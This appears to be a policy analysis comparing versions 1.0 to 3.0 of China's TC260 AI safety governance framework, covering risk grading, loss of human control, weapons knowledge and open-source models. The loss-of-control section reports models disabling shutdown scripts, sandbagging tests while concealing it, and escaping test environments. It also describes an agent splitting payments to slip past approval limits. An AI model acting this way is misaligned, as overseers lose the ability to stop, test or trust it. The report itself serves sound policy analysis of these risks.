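Probability is also ambiguous. Suppose the companion chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each year, while the triage software dangerously misjudges one patient in ten thousand. Each year, the chatbot would seriously harm 20 of its 20 million users, and the software would misjudge about seven of the hospital's 73,000 emergency patients. The chatbot would be a hundred times safer for an individual but have more victims. A grader who measures probability per person would call the chatbot's risk remote, while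 one who measures the probability that anyone is harmed would call it nearly certain.

An appendix to the draft lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. These only partly match the expanded categories of Framework 2.0, although China Briefing sees them as mirroring those categories. They look more like version 1.0's four headings for application risks, with derivative risks added to one of them. Ethics is a separate domain, as it was before 2.0. A company that uses both the draft and Framework 2.0 would have to file the same concern under different headings.

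TC260 made developers and operators responsible for grading, which seems to be the only practicable arrangement for an industry that China Briefing puts at over 5,300 active companies. But companies have a reason to grade themselves leniently if a higher level brings more work. One possible check is to combine companies' own assessments with verification by third parties and with reviews and spot checks by regulators. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft Framework 3.0, describes such a system in China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report taken from CCTV News.

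The testing needed for such checks is still incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, says in the same report that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Until such testing exists, a third party could confirm a product's industry and number of users more easily than its probability of failure.

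The reported deadline for comments on the draft may be wrong. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of technology rules, both give it as 13 September 2027, and China Briefing remarks that 14 months is unusually long for a consultation. USITO (2026), a trade body for American technology companies in China, reports that another batch of TC260 drafts had a 60-day comment period, from 26 August to 25 October 2026. Sixty days from 15 July 2026 is 13 September 2026, exactly a year before the reported deadline, so the year 2027 looks like a mistake. If it is, the consultation has ended and TC260 can finalise the standard. Otherwise, companies have about nine more months to comment.

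### Grading in version 3.0

Under the principle of "risk-oriented and agile governance", Framework 3.0 still grades risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and application scale. TC260 did not replace these criteria with probability and severity, although the draft standard had appeared two months earlier. The Chinese list ends with *deng* (等), which often means "and so on", so TC260 may have left room for other criteria.

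The same sentence also calls for countermeasures that match the grade. The corresponding principle in version 1.0 promised only "tailored preventive measures" and did not mention grading. China National Radio likewise reports that version 3.0 puts more emphasis than earlier versions on classifying and grading risks and on fitting governance measures to the risk level. Matching measures to grades gives grading a clearer purpose, but a company still needs to know which measures belong to which level.

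Appendix 1 of version 3.0 covers the grading principles in three pages of the Chinese text, while the new appendix on managing the risks of AI agents takes nine. The heading "grading principles" suggests that TC260 intends the framework to give general guidance on grading and leaves the detailed procedure to the standard. For now, companies therefore have two official starting points, the framework's three criteria and the draft's estimate of probability and severity. The two are compatible if a grader uses the criteria as evidence for the estimate, but a company that scores the criteria directly could reach a different level from one that follows the draft.

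### Criticism and adaptation by sector

Sheehan and Singer call the grading scheme in 2.0 "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". The worked example supports "high-level", since the scheme was too general to show even which of two familiar products should be graded higher. The scheme could also be bureaucratic, because five official-sounding levels can make loose judgments look precise, and grading may become a routine task that changes nothing about the product.

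Sheehan and Singer also report that version 2.0 calls on each sector's regulators to adopt the scheme and adapt it to their own field. On this view, the national scale is deliberately vague. A health regulator can judge what counts as a major risk in an emergency ward far better than a cybersecurity committee can, and a single set of cut-offs would suit neither hospitals nor banks.

On 18 July 2026, three days after the draft grading standard came out, TC260's working group on AI safety met in Shanghai and voted on moving six sector guidance documents towards public comment, according to *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026), a news account on the portal Sina. The documents cover broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. Members discussed how to refine the provisions for each sector's uses, risks and regulatory needs. The account does not mention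 the five levels, so it is unclear how far the sector documents will depend on the common scale.

Education is an example of a sector that might want its own grading scheme. Starting from the rules on online content that may harm minors, in force since 1 March 2026, 郭 and 冯 argue that schools need different risk thresholds and conditions of entry for different uses of AI, because children are less able to judge what they see online and protect themselves. They complain that schools lack standards and supervision. They also warn that regulating too early or too strictly could stifle innovation, while regulating too late or too weakly makes the risks harder and more expensive to control. A scheme built this way would give users' age much more weight than the framework's three criteria explicitly do.

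However, if sectors adapt the levels differently, so that the health regulator's "major" is the finance regulator's "considerable", people can't use them to compare risks across the economy, which is one of the main reasons to have a national scale. Some products also have no obvious sector. The triage system clearly belongs to health, but a companion chatbot might be entertainment for one user, a study aid for another and informal therapy for a third. Its operator would have to rely on the general scheme, or on separate rules such as the CAC's 2026 measures for human-like services.

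TC260 is preparing a mandatory national standard for AI agents, which cross sectors even more freely. Members of the same working group also discussed progress on the standard, *Basic Requirements for the Application Security of AI Agents*.

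## What changed in the passages on loss of human control?

All three versions warn that AI might escape human control, and TC260 has given the warning more weight each time. Version 1.0 covered the subject in one sentence about the future and proposed almost no response. Version 2.0 added a principle, an appendix on trustworthy AI and a measure for stopping systems in an emergency. In version 3.0, TC260 reports that some models already resist shutdown and deceive their testers, and it lists such behaviour as a fault in the models themselves.

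| | Framework 1.0 | Framework 2.0 | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the risk appears | Application risks, under ethics | Derivative risks | All three categories |
| When it arises | In the future | In the future | Partly in current models |
| What brings it about | Fast technical progress | A sudden leap in intelligence | Mainly models and agents pursuing ordinary tasks |
| Principle on preventing loss of control | No | Yes | Yes |
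| Appendix on trustworthy AI | No | Yes | Yes |

### A single sentence in version 1.0

In version 1.0, the warning about loss of human control is entry 3.2.4(c), the last of the ethical risks and the last of all 26 risks in the framework. TC260 wrote that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". In the entry's heading, TC260 placed all of this "in the future".

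Some of these steps would make a system harder to stop. An AI with its own money and computers no longer depends on its operator, and one with copies elsewhere survives when the operator deletes the original. But software doesn't need self-awareness to take the other steps. Computer worms, for example, have copied themselves across networks for decades without it. TC260 did not explain whether each step leads to the next, or why an AI would seek power.

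The table at the end of 1.0 pairs the risk of losing human control with only one countermeasure, 4.2.4(b), which calls for "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" in AI systems that serve key sectors. The measure suits a power company whose software breaks down, but it doesn't cover research laboratories or consumer apps, where a model that copies itself could just as well start out.

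The governance measures in the table are no better matched to the risk of uncontrollable AI, because TC260 linked the two that would help most to other risks. It linked the emergency-response system for AI incidents (5.7) to flaws in chips, software and supply chains. It linked the research programme on explainability (5.6) only to risks from models and algorithms, although the programme is partly meant to prevent harm from "unintended decisions made by AI systems".

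Version 1.0 had firmer provisions on human control in the everyday sense. Under guideline 6.3(h), users in key sectors should ensure that AI products "operate under human authorization and remain subject to human control". Under 6.3(i), they should not rely completely on AI for decisions, should record the cases in which people overrule it, and should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. Service providers should support users in this supervision.

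The nearest equivalent for developers is the call in guideline 6.1(d) for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", meaning methods that make a system's behaviour match human values. TC260 gave no further detail. Most of the explicit duty to keep control therefore fell on the organisations that use AI, such as ministries. They can ignore a system's advice, but they have the least influence over how a model behaves and can't retrain one that conceals what it is doing.

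### A sudden leap in version 2.0

Version 2.0 moves the warning to the new category of derivative risks. In the passage that Jiang quotes, it says that nobody can rule out sudden, "beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" in the future. The next steps are the same as in 1.0: acquiring resources, self-replication, self-awareness and the search for power. The result is a risk of AI "vying with humanity for control". This sounds slightly milder than seizing control, but the difference may come from the translation.

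The important addition in version 2.0 is the possibility of a sudden leap in the technology. Version 1.0 attributed the danger to the technology's "fast development", which regulators could in principle follow from year to year. A leap could happen between two rounds of testing or two editions of the framework. That would be a reason to prefer safeguards that developers install in advance over rules that officials tighten as evidence comes in. The passage Jiang quotes does not give a cause for the leap or any signs that one is near.

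Researchers had already tested language models for self-replication when version 2.0 came out. *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested 21 models in two situations. In one, a model faced a surge in demand and could copy itself to cope with the load. In the other, someone was reducing the computing resources available to the model. The researchers divided the process into recognising that something had to change, forming an intention to replicate, making the copy and checking that it had worked. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, over half the models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

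The researchers designed both situations to give a model a reason to copy itself, so the result doesn't show how often models would do so in normal use. Still, both situations gave the models an ordinary job and a practical problem, and neither involved self-awareness or a sudden leap in intelligence. In this respect the clause in 2.0 lagged behind research from the laboratory where Wang Yingchun, one of the framework's official commentators, works.

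### The new principle and the appendix

Version 2.0 adds a fifth principle, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. Jiang reports that Hong Yanqing, the Beijing cybersecurity professor, reads it as a guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development.

The principle is number 1.5 in version 3.0, where TC260 calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. TC260 singles out AI agents whose behaviour gets out of control as a prominent risk.

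Version 2.0 made human control a general principle. Version 1.0 already required it in almost the same words, but only in the guideline for key sectors, as advice to certain users. Wang goes further than Hong and describes the core objective as having changed from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang calls this a "major leap" in governance logic, which overstates the change.

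Version 2.0 supports the principle with an appendix, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", which, according to Sheehan and Singer, lists loss of control first. It says developers should build a human control system into the "critical stages" of an AI system, so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". According to Jiang, the appendix also requires value alignment. In 3.0 it takes up two pages of the Chinese text.

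To follow the first item, a developer would have to decide which stages are critical, make the system wait for approval at each one, and show the person in charge enough information to judge. Suppose a company uses an AI agent for purchasing. The agent can compare suppliers by itself, but any payment above 10,000 yuan has to wait for a manager's approval. The developer must also decide what happens when the manager doesn't answer. If the payment goes through after an hour of silence, the manager can veto it but doesn't really make the final decision.

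Even a careful design can fail in use. The agent might split a payment of 50,000 yuan into ten of 5,000, and the manager would see none of them. A manager who gets 300 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. In both cases the manager still has formal authority over the agent's actions but no longer controls them in practice.

"Critical stages" could also mean stages in a system's life, such as the end of training or public release. On that reading, a person would have to approve a new model before release, but the model could then act without further approval. The two readings would lead to very different products. Neither Jiang nor Sheehan and Singer report a definition.

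### Circuit breakers and one-click control

Version 2.0 also contains a countermeasure for when ordinary supervision has failed. Sheehan and Singer quote it as "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control", for use in "extreme situations". Geopolitechs lists it as "kill switches".

A household circuit breaker cuts the current automatically when it gets too strong, and stock exchanges use the same term for an automatic halt in trading. An AI circuit breaker would presumably disconnect a system when some measurement passed a limit. One-click control seems to mean that a person could stop or take over the system with a single command.

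For a circuit breaker, the developer of the purchasing agent would need to choose something to measure, such as payments per hour or attempts to log in to systems unrelated to purchasing, and set a limit on it. The limit should be low enough to stop the agent before the money is gone, but not so low that the agent stops constantly and staff turn the breaker off. The monitor should run where the agent cannot change it.

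One-click control might have to do more than stop the agent's main program. The agent may have started other programs, placed orders that suppliers are already filling, or stored passwords that still work, and a useful button would have to deal with all of these. It would also have to leave the system in a safe state, which is easy for a chatbot and much harder for a vehicle in traffic. Version 1.0's advice about being able to return to human or traditional methods becomes more important here, because people will hesitate to press the button if nothing can replace the system.

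Neither device gives the developer control over an open-source model running on somebody else's computer. Only the person running that copy can stop it, and that person may be the one misusing it. TC260 warns in 3.0 that users may remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open-source models and that nobody can update every copy.

Published accounts of 2.0 leave three practical matters open:

- **Triggers.** They give no definition of an extreme situation, so a developer doesn't know what the breaker should respond to.
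- **Tests.** They mention no required drills and no standard that a shutdown mechanism has to meet.
- **Authority.** They do not identify who may use the control. An operator loses money whenever a service stops and may wait too long. A regulator has less reason to wait but knows less about the system.

On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 came out, TC260 published practice guidelines on emergency response for AI service providers. They cover harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, but do not refer to loss of control. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity, require companies to notify regulators of significant ones, and include suspending a service among the ways to contain the damage.

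The severity scale would also be a poor trigger because it depends on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. An agent that had copied itself to an outside server but not yet damaged anything would probably get a low score, even though this might be the best time to stop it. AI Safety in China nevertheless expects the reporting channels and response teams to be useful for more extreme risks later.

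Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council, China's central government, legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. According to AI Safety in China's account, Zhou insists on strict criteria for using this power, to prevent abuse. A suspension would apply to a whole technology, unlike a stop button on a single product. The proposal would also require a general AI law, and Zhou accepts that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether one is needed.

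### How seriously Chinese experts take the risk

Hong considers the material on extreme risks one of the most important updates in 2.0. In Sheehan and Singer's translation, Hong writes that the new version brought AI's possible existential risks "into policy considerations". The examples are AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour.

Both examples were already in the risk list of 1.0, so 2.0 did not introduce the subject. Hong's reading makes more sense as a claim about how the framework responds to the risk. For uncontrollable AI, 1.0 had a general line about emergency management, while 2.0 has a principle, an appendix and a shutdown measure. These are still voluntary, and "considerations" is a suitably modest word for them.

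Two months later, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that is also influential, ranked the risk lower in a report on AI safety published on 24 November 2025. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT proposed setting priorities by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. CAICT gave "medium-low priority" to self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

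CAICT judged that loss of control would do very severe harm but is unlikely in the near term, and that the technology is immature. It therefore gave this risk a lower priority than data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which it rated medium. Such leaks do less harm, but they are likely and the technology is already widely used. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

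Whether this ranking is reasonable depends on how likely loss of control is and whether people could recover from a mistake. A company that leaks customer data can compensate the customers and repair its systems. If humans permanently lost control of a very capable AI, they could not learn from the experience and try again, which is a reason to prepare before the risk becomes likely. But a regulator with a small staff can do much more today about leaks than about a system nobody has built.

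CAICT's testing seems to have followed similar priorities. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that CAICT's safety benchmark included topics such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". But the May 2025 update reported results only for hallucination. CAICT observed that foreign safety tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones mainly check whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

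The CAICT report does not directly contradict Hong, because a government can consider a risk without ranking it near the top. CAICT also answers to a different ministry from the CAC, which guided the framework. But the report is good evidence that the new passages in 2.0 did not reflect a consensus across the Chinese state that loss of control was urgent.

### Models that resist shutdown in version 3.0

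CAICT gave high priority to severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems. In 3.0, TC260 treats part of the loss-of-control problem as this kind of risk. Entry 2.1.1(d), listed among the inherent risks of models, covers behaviour that departs from expectations. To complete a task or reach a goal, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safety protections. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

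A box below the entry gives three kinds of example from industry reports, without naming the models or companies:

- Some models received an instruction to shut down and kept working, by changing or disabling the script that was supposed to stop them.
- Some models not only underperformed on purpose in tests but also concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Models trying to raise their test scores used flaws in the test environment to break out of it and enter real systems outside.

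The shutdown example shows a weakness in version 2.0's one-click control. If the button runs a script that the model can edit, the model can disable the button. A developer would have to put the off switch somewhere the model can't access, such as the hardware or a separate account that controls the power supply. TC260 writes more generally that such behaviour creates new challenges for controlling, interrupting and properly testing AI.

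The problem with testing may be the more serious one for Chinese policy. Sheehan and Singer conclude from version 2.0 that China's AI policy community is relying on technical standards and model evaluations to manage risk without heavy new regulation. Evaluations are much less useful if a model behaves well only while being watched. Concordia AI has tried to track the trend with its own monitoring platform. In a May 2026 headline in its *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

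TC260 also added autonomous cyberattack to the application risks, as entry 2.2.3(c). In this scenario, an agent exceeds its limits while trying to complete a legitimate task and carries out an attack that nobody requested. This differs from a criminal using AI to attack someone. For example, an agent that needs a file it has no permission to open might exploit a flaw in the server to get it. TC260 writes that in serious cases this could cause large-scale security incidents without warning.

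TC260 explains how this can happen in a second box. Developers now let agents use networks, run programs and change files, and the models behind them have become much better at writing code and planning over many steps. If the limits on the model's behaviour, its isolation from other systems and the live monitoring are all too weak, a mistake in its reasoning can lead directly to a real action. TC260 adds that advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and broken through the limits of test environments.

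TC260 was already working on agents between versions 2.0 and 3.0. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a TC260 report mainly about practical problems such as data leaks and the unauthorised use of tools. The report also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and "system intervention mechanisms", which, according to the newsletter, suggests some concern about loss of human control.

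Version 3.0 also keeps the older, more general warning among the derivative risks. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, where a system helps improve itself and so speeds up the next round of improvement. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology will develop faster than people can foresee or control, or in a different direction. Recursive self-improvement could cause the kind of leap that version 2.0 warned of.

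Because loss of control appears in all three categories, one incident can fall under more than one heading. A model that breaks out of a test and enters another company's server fits both the entry on unexpected behaviour and the one on autonomous attacks. This overlap is somewhat useful, because the developer can retrain the model while the operator reduces its permissions, but it also makes responsibility for preventing the incident less clear.

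### Whether 2.0 or 3.0 marks the larger break

TC260 committed itself to more in version 2.0, which introduced the principle, the appendix and the emergency stop, than in version 3.0. Wen Yuheng, the law professor who compared the three versions for CCTV News, also credits version 2.0 with the principles of trustworthy AI and sees the greater attention to agents as the main novelty of version 3.0.

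But 3.0 described the danger differently, and this is probably the larger change. In 1.0 and 2.0, the threat was an AI that becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for power. Nobody knows how to test for that, so a developer could agree with the warning and carry on as before. The entry on unexpected behaviour in 3.0 concerns a model that pursues its task too single-mindedly, which requires neither self-awareness nor a wish for power. A laboratory can test for this by telling a model to shut down a thousand times and counting how often it obeys.

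Loss of control looked like a problem for society as a whole when it was classed as an ethical or derivative risk. Classing it as an inherent risk makes it a product defect, and the company that trained the model is the obvious one to fix it. None of the published accounts of 2.0 mentions deception of evaluators or resistance to shutdown among its inherent risks. If the full list did include them, the drafters made part of this change a year earlier.

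## What changed on weapons, cyberattacks and open-source models?

Version 2.0 changed the framework's treatment of deliberate misuse mainly on weapons of mass destruction and open-source models. Version 1.0 discussed people who misuse AI to obtain weapons, while 2.0 discusses weapons knowledge that a model may already contain or be able to look up. Version 2.0 also warns about open-source models, which 1.0 only encouraged. Published accounts describe no comparable change in 2.0 on cyberattacks or the manipulation of opinion, but version 3.0 expanded the material on cyberattacks a year later.

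| Subject | Risk in Framework 1.0 | Change reported in 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Non-experts need less skill (3.2.2c) | Models contain or retrieve weapons knowledge, and terrorists could use it |
| Cyberattack | AI automates attacks and lowers the skill needed (3.2.1d) | None |
| Crime | AI teaches, conceals and equips crime (3.2.2b) | Criminals train "malicious models" |
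| Manipulation of opinion | Fake news and bots serve "cognitive warfare" (3.2.3b) | None |
| Reused and open-source models | Flaws pass to models built on other models (3.2.1e) | Defects in open-source models spread and grow |

### Weapons knowledge inside the model

Entry 3.2.2(c) of version 1.0 covers the misuse of "dual-use items and technologies". TC260 wrote that misusing AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The entry also covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit software flaws. In 2024, AI Safety in China announced version 1.0 as a framework "including frontier risks", a common term for severe dangers from the most advanced AI.

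Version 2.0 renames the risk "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of these weapons. This means that dangerous knowledge gets out, not that an AI escapes its operators. According to Jiang, the clause describes two ways this could happen. Developers often train models on broad collections of data that may include foundational knowledge about the weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents as it answers. Extremists or terrorists could exploit these capabilities to acquire know-how and even to make and use weapons, which would undermine "existing control regimes".

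This wording shifts attention from the user's intent to the information a model is trained on or can retrieve. In 1.0, the danger begins when somebody uses AI improperly, so the obvious response is to monitor users, whereas in 2.0 it begins when a developer assembles the training data or connects the model to a store of documents. Suppose a chemical manufacturer connects a chatbot to its internal archive so that engineers can search old safety reports. The model's training data may contain little about dangerous substances, but anyone who can use the chatbot can now search the archive. Under the wording of 2.0, the company should consider this risk before it connects the archive, while under 1.0 the problem begins only when someone misuses the chatbot.

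Intent still matters in version 2.0, which is more specific than version 1.0 about who might do harm. Version 1.0 mentions terrorism in its entries on crime and propaganda, but its weapons entry refers only to "non-experts". The quoted passages of 2.0 don't address what states might do with the same weapons knowledge, and they say little about the other obstacles a terrorist would face. Control regimes restrict materials and equipment as well as information, so a person with the right knowledge would still be some way from having a weapon.

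Sheehan and Singer call the clause perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern AI training "inevitably incorporates dual-use knowledge". Jiang reports weaker wording, in which training data "may include" such knowledge. If the knowledge is unavoidable, developers cannot solve the problem by choosing their data more carefully.

Other Chinese documents from the same period gave less attention to AI and weapons. On 27 November 2025, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control that described risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". According to AI Safety in China, the white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI. The newsletter suggests the government may simply have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that it had recently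 co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. CAICT's report of the same month, which gave loss of human control a medium-low priority, did not discuss these weapons. The newsletter describes this omission as surprising because CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance.

### Can developers keep the knowledge out?

Version 1.0 already called for excluding sensitive training data, which Sheehan and Singer present as one of 2.0's countermeasures to the weapons risk. Countermeasure 4.1.2(c) in 1.0 told developers to select training data strictly and "ensure exclusion of sensitive data in high-risk fields", with the same weapons as examples. The English wording that Sheehan and Singer quote from 2.0 is almost identical.

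Version 1.0 listed this measure among the remedies for flaws in data, but listed the weapons risk among the misuses of AI. It therefore proposed controlling what models know without explaining why that knowledge was dangerous. Version 2.0 kept the measure and added the explanation.

There is now good evidence that the remedy, filtering hazardous material out of training data, helps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), guidance from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, rates filtering as one of the most durable defences available. In the studies it reviews, models that had never seen the hazardous material resisted later attempts to retrain them for harm far better than models patched after training. The filtered models also did no worse on unrelated tasks.

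Patching a finished model is weaker because it tends to hide knowledge instead of deleting it. One such technique, unlearning, is meant to remove a model's knowledge of a subject. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have defeated leading unlearning methods by training the model further on as few as ten unrelated examples.

Deciding what to exclude is harder. The countermeasure covers "sensitive data", while the risk in 2.0 includes "foundational knowledge", which takes in far more text. A restricted document about a weapon is easy to classify, but a university microbiology textbook could help a terrorist and is also useful to a much larger number of doctors. Removing every such textbook would leave a model of little use to a hospital. The finding about unrelated tasks does not settle this, because medicine and vaccine research are closely related to the excluded subjects. Tse and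 colleagues add that researchers have not established which training content leads to which capabilities, so a developer can't be sure how much to remove.

Filtering also does little about retrieval. Tse and colleagues point out that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied while it is running. Data exclusion therefore addresses only the first of the two problems in the weapons clause. For the second, the organisation running the system has to decide which documents the system may search and who may query it. TC260 had a relevant measure in version 1.0, 4.2.2(a), under which AI systems should not provide services beyond a preset scope.

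Version 1.0 also proposed tracing what people ultimately use AI systems for (4.2.2b), but how far this is possible depends on who runs them. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can see what customers ask and close suspicious accounts, though it cannot see what they do with the answers. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot see the questions either. Excluding data from training is then more valuable than tracing use, because it still works when the developer can no longer monitor the model. However, only a developer that trains a model from scratch can exclude data. A company that adapts someone else's model has to accept whatever that model has already learned.

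The warning in 3.0 about personal information stored in a model's parameters assumes the same view of what a model contains. TC260's opening aims in 3.0 also include a commitment, absent from the aims in 1.0, to study shared rules for AI's "catastrophic risks".

### Open-source models in 1.0 and 2.0

Version 1.0 has one entry on the reuse of models, 3.2.1(e). Many companies build AI products by fine-tuning a foundation model, which means training a large general model further for a particular job. TC260 warned that security flaws in the foundation model would pass to the models built on it. The entry does not distinguish between open-source models and privately licensed ones.

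TC260 supported open source where it mentioned it in version 1.0. Governance measure 5.5 promotes open-source AI and an open ecosystem as a way to make the supply chain more secure. This made sense for a country worried about foreign export restrictions, because another government can't easily cut off software that Chinese companies have already downloaded.

Chinese developers then made open models much more important. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. It also released smaller versions built on open models from Alibaba and the American company Meta. By November, CAICT could test 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, all Chinese companies. Sheehan and Singer note that the Chinese government has generally supported open models.

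Version 2.0 contains two warnings about open-source models. The first is that defects can spread and grow as people adapt a model. If a popular model has a weakness that lets users trick it into revealing private data, a bank's assistant, a school's tutor and a clinic's chatbot built on it may all share that weakness, and an attacker would need to discover it only once. The developer of a hosted model can fix a weakness for every customer at once, but a fix to an open model reaches only those who install it.

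Adapting a model can also create problems that the original did not have. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. The reuse entry in 1.0 covers only flaws that a model inherits. In 2.0, the drafters are concerned that defects may grow, which is closer to this problem, though a safeguard that worked well in the original and was later weakened is not really a defect that grew.

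The second warning is about deliberate misuse: according to Sheehan and Singer, the drafters expected open foundation models to help criminals train their own "malicious models". In 1.0, the entry on crime (3.2.2b) covered terrorism, violence, gambling and drugs, and listed teaching criminal techniques, concealing illegal acts and creating tools for crime. That description fits someone using a company's chatbot, and the company can refuse requests, keep records and close the account. No company can do this to a criminal with a private model. TC260's advice in 1.0 to remove features that people might abuse would not help much either, because the criminal could restore them through training.

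How much easier open models make this depends on the model and the criminal. Tse and colleagues write that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so mainly well-resourced groups could adapt them. But one skilled group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, thousands of versions of advanced open models without their safeguards are already available on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. A criminal may therefore only need to download one of these, which is easier than the training that 2.0 warns about.

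The same concern appears in Chinese writing on biological weapons. AI Safety in China describes an essay by Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, who argues that fine-tuned models without safety features can lower the technical barriers to bioterrorism. Xiao notes that no specialised binding treaty governs the risk. The two main changes in 2.0 are connected because, if anyone can remove a model's safeguards, the only dependable protection is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

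### Was this the first official warning, and is the response too thin?

Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 "the first authoritative discussion" of risks from models with open weights, the trained parameters that make a model work. This is correct compared with version 1.0, where the entry on reuse covered part of the problem without mentioning open models, and the entry on crime did not address where criminals get their models.

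The claim depends on the word "authoritative", because Chinese specialists had already discussed the subject. In April 2024, for example, Concordia AI published a report on the responsible open-sourcing of foundation models, which Tse and colleagues cite. Concordia is an independent organisation, so its report does not refute the claim. Version 2.0 is also voluntary, but it has the CAC's backing.

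Sheehan and Singer also find the technical countermeasure unsatisfying. It calls for stronger "assessment of security flaws propagation from foundation models and open-source models", without describing a method. The criticism is fair, and the measure also addresses only the first of the two warnings. An assessment could help an honest company find flaws its product has inherited, but it would not stop a criminal from removing safeguards on purpose.

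The governance measures may offer somewhat more. Geopolitechs lists open-source security among the measures in version 2.0. Tse and colleagues describe a call for model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, tell users about the risks and their security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. They attribute this call to version 2.0 but cite version 3.0, so some of the detail may date from 2026. Clear rules would help careful users, but someone planning a crime would ignore the prohibitions, and nobody could withdraw their copy of the model.

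A stronger countermeasure would have to apply before release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers first fine-tune their own models for harmful purposes and measure what the models can then do. Testing an unmodified model shows only how it behaves with its safeguards in place. OpenAI, the American developer, ran such a test on its open model gpt-oss in 2025. According to Transformer, OpenAI delayed the release for extra safety testing and concluded that the model did not pose a "substantially" greater danger. People have since produced hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards, so the test was sensible.

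Developers can also release a model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, citing dual-use risks. It first gave access to selected security partners, who evaluated the model in controlled settings. It then offered broader access through its own service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still withhold the weights, but it would not make the published model harder to alter.

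Such precautions have drawbacks. Researchers need a model's internal parameters for some safety work, and smaller companies depend on open models because they can't afford to train their own. Tse and colleagues therefore suggest judging a release by how much danger it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. A model well below the leading systems would need only light checks, while one that exceeded the best closed models would need the most demanding evaluation and an outside audit. The countermeasure quoted from version 2.0 doesn't distinguish between models in this way.

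In entry 2.1.1(b) of version 3.0, on unreliable safety mechanisms, TC260 warned about safeguards that can be removed and model copies that nobody can update. It classified this as an inherent risk, whereas in version 1.0 it had treated the reuse of flawed models as an application risk. Developers therefore have a clearer reason to consider, when designing a model, that its safeguards might be removed.

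The same entry criticises closed models because their makers alone design the safeguards, outsiders can't easily inspect the rules behind them, users can't adjust those rules, and the safeguards may not distinguish between situations. TC260 does not say which kind of model is safer. This neutrality is consistent with China's support for open source, but it is also reasonable, since an outside researcher can examine an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one.

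### Cyberattack

Apart from its mention of cyber weapons, version 1.0 covers AI-assisted cyberattacks in a single entry, 3.2.1(d). TC260 wrote that AI can find software flaws, crack passwords, write malicious code and send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away information. It concluded that this makes attacks easier to launch and systems harder to protect.

TC260 listed two countermeasures for cyberspace risks in version 1.0, but neither addresses this concern. One protects a model from tampering while it runs, and the other controls the sensitive data a system may give out. Both would make the AI system safer, but they would not protect a hospital from an attacker using AI.

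It is unclear how version 2.0 treats cyber weapons. The passages that Jiang and Sheehan and Singer quote from the new weapons clause do not mention them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites both versions when it lists cyber weapons among the weapons of mass destruction that the framework covers, so version 2.0 probably still mentions them somewhere.

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding language on monitoring AI risks and endorsing using AI for defence. According to AI Safety in China, the amendment created no new binding duties for AI developers and did not directly address the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

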